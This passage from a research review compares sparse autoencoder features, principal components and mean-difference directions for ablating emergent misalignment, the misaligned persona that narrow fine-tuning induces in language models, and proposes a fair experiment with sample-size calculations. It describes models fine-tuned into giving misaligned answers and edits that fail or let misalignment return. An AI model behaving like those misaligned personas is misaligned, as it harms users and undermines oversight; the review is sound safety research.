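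This may not matter much if the unstable features are unimportant. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and text prediction. Unstable features mostly responded to rare details of wording and had little effect individually, but groups of them spanned similar subspaces from one run to the next.

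A concept with more than one dimension would produce this pattern. If a concept fills a plane, many different pairs of directions can describe it equally well, and each run may learn a different pair. Nadaf's persona subspaces had four dimensions per layer, so different runs might divide a persona differently. One run could produce a feature that looks like a clear toxic persona, while another could spread the same subspace over several features that are harder to recognise.

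Nobody seems to have tested whether misalignment features recur across SAEs trained with different seeds. Vetter and colleagues' features overlap with Arditi and Chen's, but both groups used the same trained SAEs, so the overlap doesn't show whether the features would recur in others.

### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan found that the most important features can be the least reproducible. The cause is massive activations. In many language models, some entries of the residual stream are enormous at a few token positions, often the first. Attention heads direct surplus attention to these positions. The values are so large that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models tested lay along the first principal component (PC1).

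A TopK SAE can reconstruct PC1 in many ways. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u any direction perpendicular to it, and suppose the activation is 10v. One feature with direction v and a value of 10 reconstructs it. Two features with directions 0.5v + 0.866u and 0.5v − 0.866u, each with a value of 10, reconstruct it equally well because their u components cancel. Training with a different seed may produce a different u. TopK limits the number of active features but doesn't penalise their size, so nothing favours the simpler solution.

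Removing one feature of the pair changes the reconstruction to 5v + 8.66u, which is too small along v and has a large component along u that the original activation didn't have. Removing both features eliminates the u component. So removing one feature can do harm because the other feature's u component is no longer canceled, even if the removed feature represents no concept of its own.

Delisle and Tan call these features tiles. Each of the ten dictionaries they examined had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features. The tiles' share of the total ablation effect was 2 to 66 times their share of the active features. To test the explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the 50 most important features, one at a time. In four badly affected models, this reproduced 88 to 100% of the average damage.

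They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained one whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. The table gives the percentage that recurred:

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, excluding features aligned with PC1 | Top 50, SAE trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
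| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

The last two columns show Delisle and Tan's remedies. The first leaves the SAE unchanged and ignores any feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01, which excluded between 0.7% and 3.9% of features. The second subtracts PC1 from the activations before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. Both largely solve the problem among the top-ranked features, but retraining without PC1 barely changes how many features recur across the whole dictionary.

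Some dictionaries did not have the problem. The two Gemma models have less of their variance along PC1, and their most important features recurred in most runs. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty also avoided the problem in every model tested, with 95 to 100% of the top 50 features recurring. In the example, their penalty would be 20 for the two-feature solution but only 10 for the single feature.

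These results are more consistent with those of Gerasimov and colleagues than they first appear, because Delisle and Tan also found that more important features were slightly more likely to recur across the whole dictionary. The pattern reverses mainly among the highest-ranked features, which are the ones researchers pick when they choose features by importance.

The study did not involve misalignment, so its relevance depends on how researchers choose their features. Searches for misalignment features rank them by how much fine-tuning changes them, and a tile would rank highly only if fine-tuning also changed the massive activations. Attribution may be more likely to rank tiles highly. A related ranking multiplies each feature's activation by its gradient, and none of its top 50 features in Qwen2.5 7B recurred. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's version of attribution subtracts an aligned answer's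 score from a misaligned one's, which should cancel damage that affects both equally.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE feature can't carry information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Researchers usually report the share of variance that an SAE explains, but massive activations can make this figure misleading. In Qwen2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance, but PC1 alone held 99.89%. The SAEs failed to explain about a third of the remaining 0.11%.

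Published dictionaries also miss a lot of the variance. One for layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, similar in size and sparsity to the one Vetter and colleagues used at layer 20, missed 23% of the variance outside PC1. Two of the published dictionaries for layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B missed 32% and 38%.

The part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct affects what the model does. When Delisle and Tan replaced Qwen2.5 7B's activations with their standard SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose by about 12%. They also cite Engels and colleagues, who showed that much of the reconstruction error can be predicted linearly from the activation, so it isn't just random noise. If part of a misaligned persona lies in that error, projection can remove it because it operates on the whole activation, but setting features to zero can't, however many features a researcher chooses.

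### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep specific features from taking over a general feature's role. They use nested dictionaries, such as the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000, and the full set. Each dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the training loss adds up the errors. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 features and "short" is not. If the S feature didn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary would fail to reconstruct the letter information, and the total error would rise. In an ordinary SAE, the error wouldn't have to rise, because training uses only the full dictionary, where the "short" feature can supply the letter information.

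The argument is sound for the spelling example but less certain for misalignment. Nesting protects a general feature only if that feature gets a place in a small dictionary that excludes its children. Those places go to the features that most reduce reconstruction error, so a feature for a rare persona may again be left out. No known experiment has compared how well nested and ordinary dictionaries work for ablating misalignment.

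Other designs build the relation between features into the dictionary more directly. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns a hierarchy of features, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) represents concepts with subspaces instead of single directions. Both measure absorption with the first-letter task, which is a good benchmark because every word has a correct answer. However, a dictionary that handles spelling well could still divide a persona badly among its features. Adjusting an ordinary SAE is unlikely to be enough, since Chanin and colleagues found that no size or sparsity eliminated absorption.

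### Ablating groups of features

Removing a group of features can deal with splitting, and the results on reproducible subspaces suggest that a group may be more stable than its members. Delisle and Tan's results on massive activations provide a test. When they removed Qwen2.5 7B's top 50 features one at a time, the sideways parts accounted for 92% of the damage. When they removed a group of 141 features aligned with PC1 together, the sideways parts alone raised the loss by 0.66, compared with 7.72 for the whole group. Most of the spurious damage had cancelled out, as expected from the two-feature example.

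The group was only partly reproducible, though. In Qwen, the subspaces spanned by such groups in different runs had an average squared cosine of 0.36, compared with 0.04 expected by chance and 1 for identical subspaces. In GPT-2, the average was 0.68, compared with 0.59 expected by chance.

BLOCK-EM offers some support for using groups of features against misalignment. However, its penalty is gentler than projecting out 20 directions, which would also remove any harmless content along them.

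### Choosing features by their effect

Choosing features by their effects avoids relying on labels, but the result depends on which effect is measured. Delisle and Tan tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are" by copying feature values from a sentence with a different subject. For each model, they took the 50 features whose removal raised the loss most and picked the five that worked best. They counted an edit as a success only if the verb stayed the same when they copied values from a sentence with the same subject but a different distracting noun.

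With the original ranking, the edits never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen2.5 7B. Excluding features aligned with PC1 raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, which didn't have this problem, the rate stayed at about 65%. Replacing the chosen features with their closest matches from another training run gave nearly the same rates, so the features' effects were reproducible, as well as their directions.

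A large effect on the loss is therefore a poor reason to choose a feature for a particular behaviour. The steering tests in the misalignment searches are better because they measure misaligned answers, but the most direct test for an ablation is to ablate each shortlisted feature and count the misaligned answers that remain.

### Problems that simpler directions share

Principal components and mean differences are also hard to label. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so the passages that activate it can be compared with the rest. Principal components and mean differences are dense directions, so almost every activation has some component along them, positive or negative, and the passages with the most extreme values may not be representative of the others. A principal component comes with no description. A mean difference can be described by the contrast that produced it, such as misaligned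 against aligned answers, but that description doesn't show whether the difference also contains tone or format.

Some of the SAE's problems don't apply to principal components or mean differences. Neither method has a dictionary that could split or absorb a concept, and neither loses anything to reconstruction error. Repeating either calculation on the same data gives the same answer, apart from the arbitrary sign of a principal component, though different data can change the result.

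Massive activations are a serious problem for principal components. Delisle and Tan replaced each model's PC1 component with its average value and measured the loss on ordinary text:

| Model | No edit | PC1 | PC2 | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

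In Qwen, mean-ablating this one direction destroyed the model's ability to predict text. Using a separate average for each token position avoided the damage in Llama but not in Qwen, where the loss was still 4.44.

Computing components from the differences between two answers or two models should remove much of this direction, because massive activations depend little on the content of the text. Leaving out the first token also helped in Llama, where it reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7%. A mean difference can pick up the same direction, because even a tiny relative difference in the massive values between the two sets of activations may outweigh everything else in the average.

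## What would a fair comparison measure?

A fair comparison would ablate mean differences, principal components and SAE features in the same misaligned model, adjust each ablation until it removes the same amount of misalignment, and measure what else the model has lost. As of October 2026, no group seems to have published a detailed protocol for this experiment. Existing studies provide most of what it needs, including models, dictionaries and controls, and their results suggest roughly how many answers it would require.

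### What researchers plan to test

Work on concept ablation fine-tuning comes closest to a stated plan for this comparison. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Casademunt and colleagues discuss ablating a direction computed from labelled examples, which would avoid the need to interpret principal components or SAE features, but did not test it. Drake and Eberstadt tried this variant by projecting out a single mean difference during fine-tuning, which reduced misalignment and preserved the model's narrow coding skill. But they did not test principal components or SAE features alongside it, and Casademunt and colleagues had used different models, so the results can't rank the three methods.

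Other groups plan different work:

- Soligo and colleagues summarise their mean-difference experiments in a post, *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment*. They want to study how the direction acts in aligned models, and why dissimilar misalignment directions have similar effects in later layers.
- Nadaf proposes extracting the persona subspace from a base model, editing a different set of weight directions after training, and measuring how far the activation and weight subspaces overlap.
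- Haseeb and Tahir call for new prompts and independent training runs.
- Arditi and Chen stopped their project when they learned of OpenAI's similar work. The loose ends they list in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* concern the SAE's training data, the prompts for computing the mean difference, and ways to automate the choice of features.
- megasilverfist (2025), in *megasilverfist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists eleven groups of planned experiments. One would test whether steering vectors learned from one kind of norm violation work on another.

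None of these plans compares SAE features with principal components or mean differences, so the design below is a proposal based on the strengths and gaps of earlier studies.

### One model, one layer, one operation

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good model to start with. Ustaomeroglu and Qu showed that fine-tuning can make it give misaligned answers often enough that an ablation would have plenty to remove. They also showed that the model can learn to give bad financial advice without most of the general misalignment, so if an ablation fails to separate the two, the model is not the reason.

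Arditi and Chen released SAEs for every fourth layer of this model, but about 0.5% of the training text was misaligned data, including insecure code and bad medical advice. That is about 2.5 million of the 500 million training activations. A mean difference computed from 50 pairs of answers would then be compared with SAEs trained on far more examples of the same kind. Arditi and Chen also trained an SAE at layer 11 on only ordinary text and conversations, and still found misalignment features in it. Using that SAE would make the comparison fairer.

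All methods should edit the same layers. In one misaligned model, Soligo and colleagues reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1% by ablating a single mean difference, and to 0% by using a separate mean difference for each layer. Arditi and Chen set features to zero in only one layer, and some misalignment remained. The difference between those two results would reflect the number of layers edited more than the choice of directions. The simplest approach would be to edit one layer in every condition first, then project the same directions out of all layers.

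The operation needs the same care, because projection works with any direction but setting a feature to zero requires an SAE's encoder. If researchers compared zeroed features with a projected mean difference, they would be changing the direction and the operation at once. Running the SAE features both ways solves this:

| Condition | Source of the directions | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Misaligned minus aligned answers | Projection |
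| Principal components | Variation among the same pairs of answers | Projection |
| SAE directions | Decoder directions of the chosen features | Projection |
| SAE features | The same chosen features | Set to zero |
| Filtered mean difference | Mean difference, restricted to the chosen features | Projection |
| Random directions | Chance | Projection |

The comparison should also test a mean-ablation version of each projection, which replaces the removed component with its average in the original model. OpenAI found that some assistant features were less active after harmful fine-tuning, and only this version could restore any of them.

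Starting with ablation at inference saves compute, because every condition can share one fine-tuned model. The best few conditions can then be tested with the projection applied throughout fine-tuning, which requires separate training runs for each condition.

### Equal numbers of directions

Ten SAE features can span ten dimensions, while a mean difference spans one. A fair test would compare the methods with one direction each, then with three, ten and twenty. Researchers can get several mean-difference directions by computing one for each topic and orthogonalizing them. Soligo and colleagues computed separate directions for misaligned answers about gender, medicine and money. These had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment direction, so 10% to 58% of each one's squared length was orthogonal to it.

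Random directions used as a control should match the chosen ones both in number and in how much of the activation they remove. Nadaf matched only the number and says the other control still needs to be run. It could be built by drawing many random subspaces from the leading principal components of activations on ordinary text, then keeping those that contain about the same share of the activations' squared length as the chosen subspace.

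A single random draw isn't enough either, and each of Nadaf's random conditions uses only one. Haseeb and Tahir used more in an experiment on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. In each misaligned model, they replaced the output of five chosen heads with the original model's output, and did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Replacing the chosen heads left fewer misaligned answers than replacing any of the random sets. If the chosen set were no better than a random one, it would still come first out of eleven about 9% of the time. With nineteen random sets, that chance would be 5%.

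Delisle and Tan identified SAE features, called tiles, whose removal does outsized damage. Tiles make up about 1% of features, so a random set of ten has roughly a 10% chance of including one. Excluding tiles from both the chosen and the random sets would prevent a few of them from determining the result.

### Equal data and effort

The SAE's biggest advantage is usually in selection, where researchers test many features and keep a few. Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 features before settling on ten, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered with 500 to find 20. Most mean differences come from one calculation, perhaps with a choice of layer. If the SAE features work better, the extra searching could be the reason.

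Every method should therefore start from the same pairs of answers and get the same number of trial ablations, say 100. For principal components, the candidates could be the leading components at several layers and token positions. For mean differences, the candidates could come from different subsets of prompts, or from comparing two models instead of two sets of answers. The attribution formula of Dupre la Tour and Mossing could shortlist all the candidates by the same measure.

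People who interpret the candidates should spend equal time on each method, without knowing which method produced the passages they read. Hiding the source completely would be difficult, because an SAE feature is inactive on most text and a principal component rarely is. Showing only the most extreme passages for each candidate would help, but it would also hide an advantage of sparse features. It might be best to run the selection once with labels and once using only the measured effect of each trial ablation.

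A fair comparison should also run the whole SAE procedure on several dictionaries. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that features split differently across dictionary sizes and random seeds. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed features from image-recognition networks, then repeated the removal using each feature's closest match in an SAE trained with another seed. The second removal nearly reproduced the first in only 12 to 70% of pairs, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. Language models may behave differently, but a result from one dictionary could easily be due to chance.

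Fine-tuning seeds seem to matter less. Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model with three seeds and repeated their ranking. All ten of their chosen Llama features stayed in the top 200 for all three seeds. In Qwen, five of the ten did, and nine stayed there for at least two seeds. Selecting directions on one training run and ablating them in another would test this properly.

### Questions that played no part in the selection

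An edit looks better than it is when researchers choose it and measure it on the same questions. Suppose ten edits each leave a true misalignment rate of 10%, and researchers measure each on 240 answers, the number Vetter and colleagues used for each rate. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the lowest of the ten will be about 7% on average. This bias favors methods with more candidate edits to choose from, which in practice means the SAE.

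Haseeb and Tahir divided their 69 prompts into 50 for finding directions and heads, 10 for checking them and 9 for the final test. Using separate sets is right, but nine prompts are too few for a precise test. Replacing the chosen heads in their medical model lowered misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9%, with a 95% interval of 5.6 to 27.1 points for the reduction.

Researchers should also choose the main comparison before seeing any results. With six conditions, several ranks and several outcomes, they could otherwise find a favourable comparison for almost any method. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) states which of its analyses the researchers specified in advance. They specified its comparison of ways to select sets of features later, after seeing the overall results but before running that comparison.

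### Comparing at equal misalignment

Suppose an ablated mean difference lowers misalignment from 40% to 2% and the narrow task from 80% to 50%, while SAE features lower them to 10% and 70%. Neither method is clearly better, because the mean difference removed more of both. Researchers can weaken the projection by removing only a fraction s of the component:

x′ = x − s (r · x) r

They then lower s until the mean difference also leaves 10% misalignment. If narrow-task performance is then 60%, the SAE features are more selective, and if it is 75%, the mean difference is. SAE feature ablation can be scaled the same way, by subtracting s zⱼdⱼ instead of zⱼdⱼ. Plotting narrow-task performance against misalignment for several values of s would show the trade-off without relying on one arbitrary strength.

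The narrow task needs a score that doesn't come from the alignment judge, since the loss of the narrow behaviour in Nadaf's results was partly an effect of using the same judge for both. It would also help to include two narrow tasks, such as insecure code and bad financial advice, because a method could separate misalignment from one task but not the other.

Measuring general ability requires much larger tests than earlier studies used. Haseeb and Tahir checked their edits on 30 multiple-choice mathematics questions and found that scores changed by at most one question. But at 22 correct out of 30, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the check would miss quite serious damage. Testing on a few thousand benchmark questions and measuring the model's loss on ordinary text would detect smaller effects.

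A fair comparison should also measure whether the model can still write a convincing villain when a user asks for one. When Nadaf constrained which weight directions fine-tuning could change, a score for portraying a capable bad character fell from 9.31 to 3.50. With a random constraint of the same size, the score was 9.56. If SAE features are more specific than principal components or mean differences, the difference is likely to appear on this test, because misalignment and fictional villainy have much in common.

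Coherence belongs beside every misalignment rate, preferably with the rate calculated both with and without incoherent answers in the denominator.

A fair comparison would also measure whether an ablation works in other fine-tuned models, to test whether it removes something general. SAE features would have to transfer as well as Soligo and colleagues' mean difference. That direction came from a model fine-tuned on medical data, but ablating it lowered misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model fine-tuned on extreme sports.

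A fair comparison would also measure whether misalignment returns. With projection during fine-tuning, training should continue for at least two epochs, since misalignment had returned by then under BLOCK-EM's penalty. For edits to a finished model's weights, Nadaf measured how strongly one has to push the model along the persona subspace before misalignment reappears. Removing the subspace from the weights left that threshold unchanged at 0.15, so the edit had not made the model harder to misalign. The final test should also include prompts that resemble the training data, because other prompts can fail to reveal misalignment.

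### Three predictions

If SAE features isolate misalignment, ablating them should preserve more of the model's performance on the narrow task than ablating the other directions does, at the same misalignment rate. If projecting out the decoder directions gives this advantage, that would mean the dictionary contains better directions than the simpler methods find. If only setting the features to zero helps, the benefit comes from the encoder, and a mean difference with a well-designed readout might do as well.

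If misalignment is instead spread over many directions, the dense subspace spanned by one to three principal components should remove more misalignment than the same number of SAE features, and the gap should shrink as the number grows. Soligo and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of spread when they induced misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which adds a varying multiple of one fixed direction to the activations. That direction had a cosine of only 0.04 with the mean difference. Removing the mean difference from it lowered misalignment by just 30%, so most of the adapter's effect didn't depend on the mean difference.

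Feature splitting would produce a similar result even if misalignment were a single concept. Repeating the test with a smaller dictionary could distinguish the two explanations. If splitting is the cause, a smaller dictionary should split the concept less, so a few of its features should remove most of the misalignment. If misalignment has many dimensions, a smaller dictionary should not help much.

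The remaining possibility is that SAE features work better because somebody has thrown out the irrelevant ones. The filtered mean difference tests this. If the chosen features' decoder directions are the columns of D_S, and d is the mean difference, the filtered direction is

h = D_S (D_Sᵀ D_S)⁻¹ D_Sᵀ d

scaled to unit length. This is the part of d that the chosen features can express. There must be at least two of them, because with one feature h is simply that feature's direction.

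For example, let d = (3, 1, 2), where the coordinates are malice, sarcasm and medical vocabulary. A researcher keeps the SAE features for malice and sarcasm and rejects the one for vocabulary. The filtered direction is (3, 1, 0) before scaling. If all three directions are orthogonal, projection removes these shares of the squared length of activations that contain just one of the concepts:

| Projected out | Malice | Sarcasm | Medical vocabulary |
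|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 64% | 7% | 29% |
| Filtered mean difference | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Both chosen features | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If selection explains the result, the filtered direction should close the gap between the mean difference and the SAE features. It would close only part of the gap if misalignment also depends on sarcasm by itself, because ablating the filtered direction would barely affect sarcasm.

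This kind of filtering has been tried before. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes an attempt at DeepMind to improve steering vectors for concepts such as anger by removing the interpretable but irrelevant SAE features in them. That work concerned steering, so it doesn't show that filtering helps an ablation.

Even if the filtered direction closed the gap, the filtering would still depend on the SAE. Another condition would test whether the SAE is necessary by subtracting style and topic from the mean difference using labelled contrasts, such as formal and casual versions of the same text. If this works just as well, researchers can get the same benefit without training an SAE, at least for the unwanted traits they think of in advance.

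### How many answers the test needs

Suppose one method leaves 2% of answers misaligned and another leaves 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.05, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0475 = 0.0671, and n comes to about 585.

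Answers to the same question are not independent, because some questions bring out misalignment much more readily than others. With m answers per question and a within-question correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. At ρ = 0.1 the design makes a large difference:

| Answers per question | Factor | Questions needed | Total answers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
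| 1 | 1.0 | 585 | 585 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 190 | 760 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 111 | 1,110 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 69 | 3,450 |

Writing more questions is therefore much more efficient than sampling more answers to each one. Under these assumptions, the eight standard questions could never be enough, because they are worth at most 8 / 0.1 = 80 independent answers, however many answers researchers collect. Drake and Eberstadt's 800 answers per condition, at 100 per question, would be worth about 73. This limit applies to conclusions about unrelated questions in general. A claim about those eight questions alone would need only the 585 answers.

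Asking the same questions in every condition reduces the number of answers needed, because a question that draws misaligned answers in one condition tends to do so in the others. If the questions' misalignment rates have a correlation of 0.5 between two conditions, 43 questions with 50 answers each would be enough, which reduces the total from 3,450 answers to 2,150. But the assumed correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same question may be too low. Nadaf treats groups of related prompts as the unit of analysis, and the 95% interval for the unedited misaligned model is 21.3% to 34.6%. It would have been only about 25% to 30% if the model's 2,100 answers had been independent. At a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same question, the unpaired test would need about 6,300 answers with 50 per question, but only about 940 with four per question.

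Comparing the three methods pairwise requires three tests instead of one. Dividing the 5% significance level among them raises the number of independent answers needed from 585 to about 780, or to about 4,600 answers if each question is answered 50 times.

Measuring the narrow task may take an even larger sample than measuring misalignment. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 independent answers per condition, and a five-point loss is the most that Nadaf was willing to accept. The narrow-task measurement is the more important one if the main prediction is that SAE features preserve the narrow task. It is easy to write a thousand different finance questions and sample one answer to each.

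When the ablation takes place during fine-tuning, results also vary between training runs. In three runs of the same recipe on bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt found an average misalignment rate of 24.2% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Sampling 800 independent answers per run would produce a standard deviation of about 1.5 points by itself. Because variances add, differences between the runs would account for roughly another 2 points. With three runs per condition, that variation alone would give the difference between two conditions a standard error of 1.6 points, however many answers were sampled. The variation is probably smaller when misalignment is down to a few percent, but three runs are too few to assume so.
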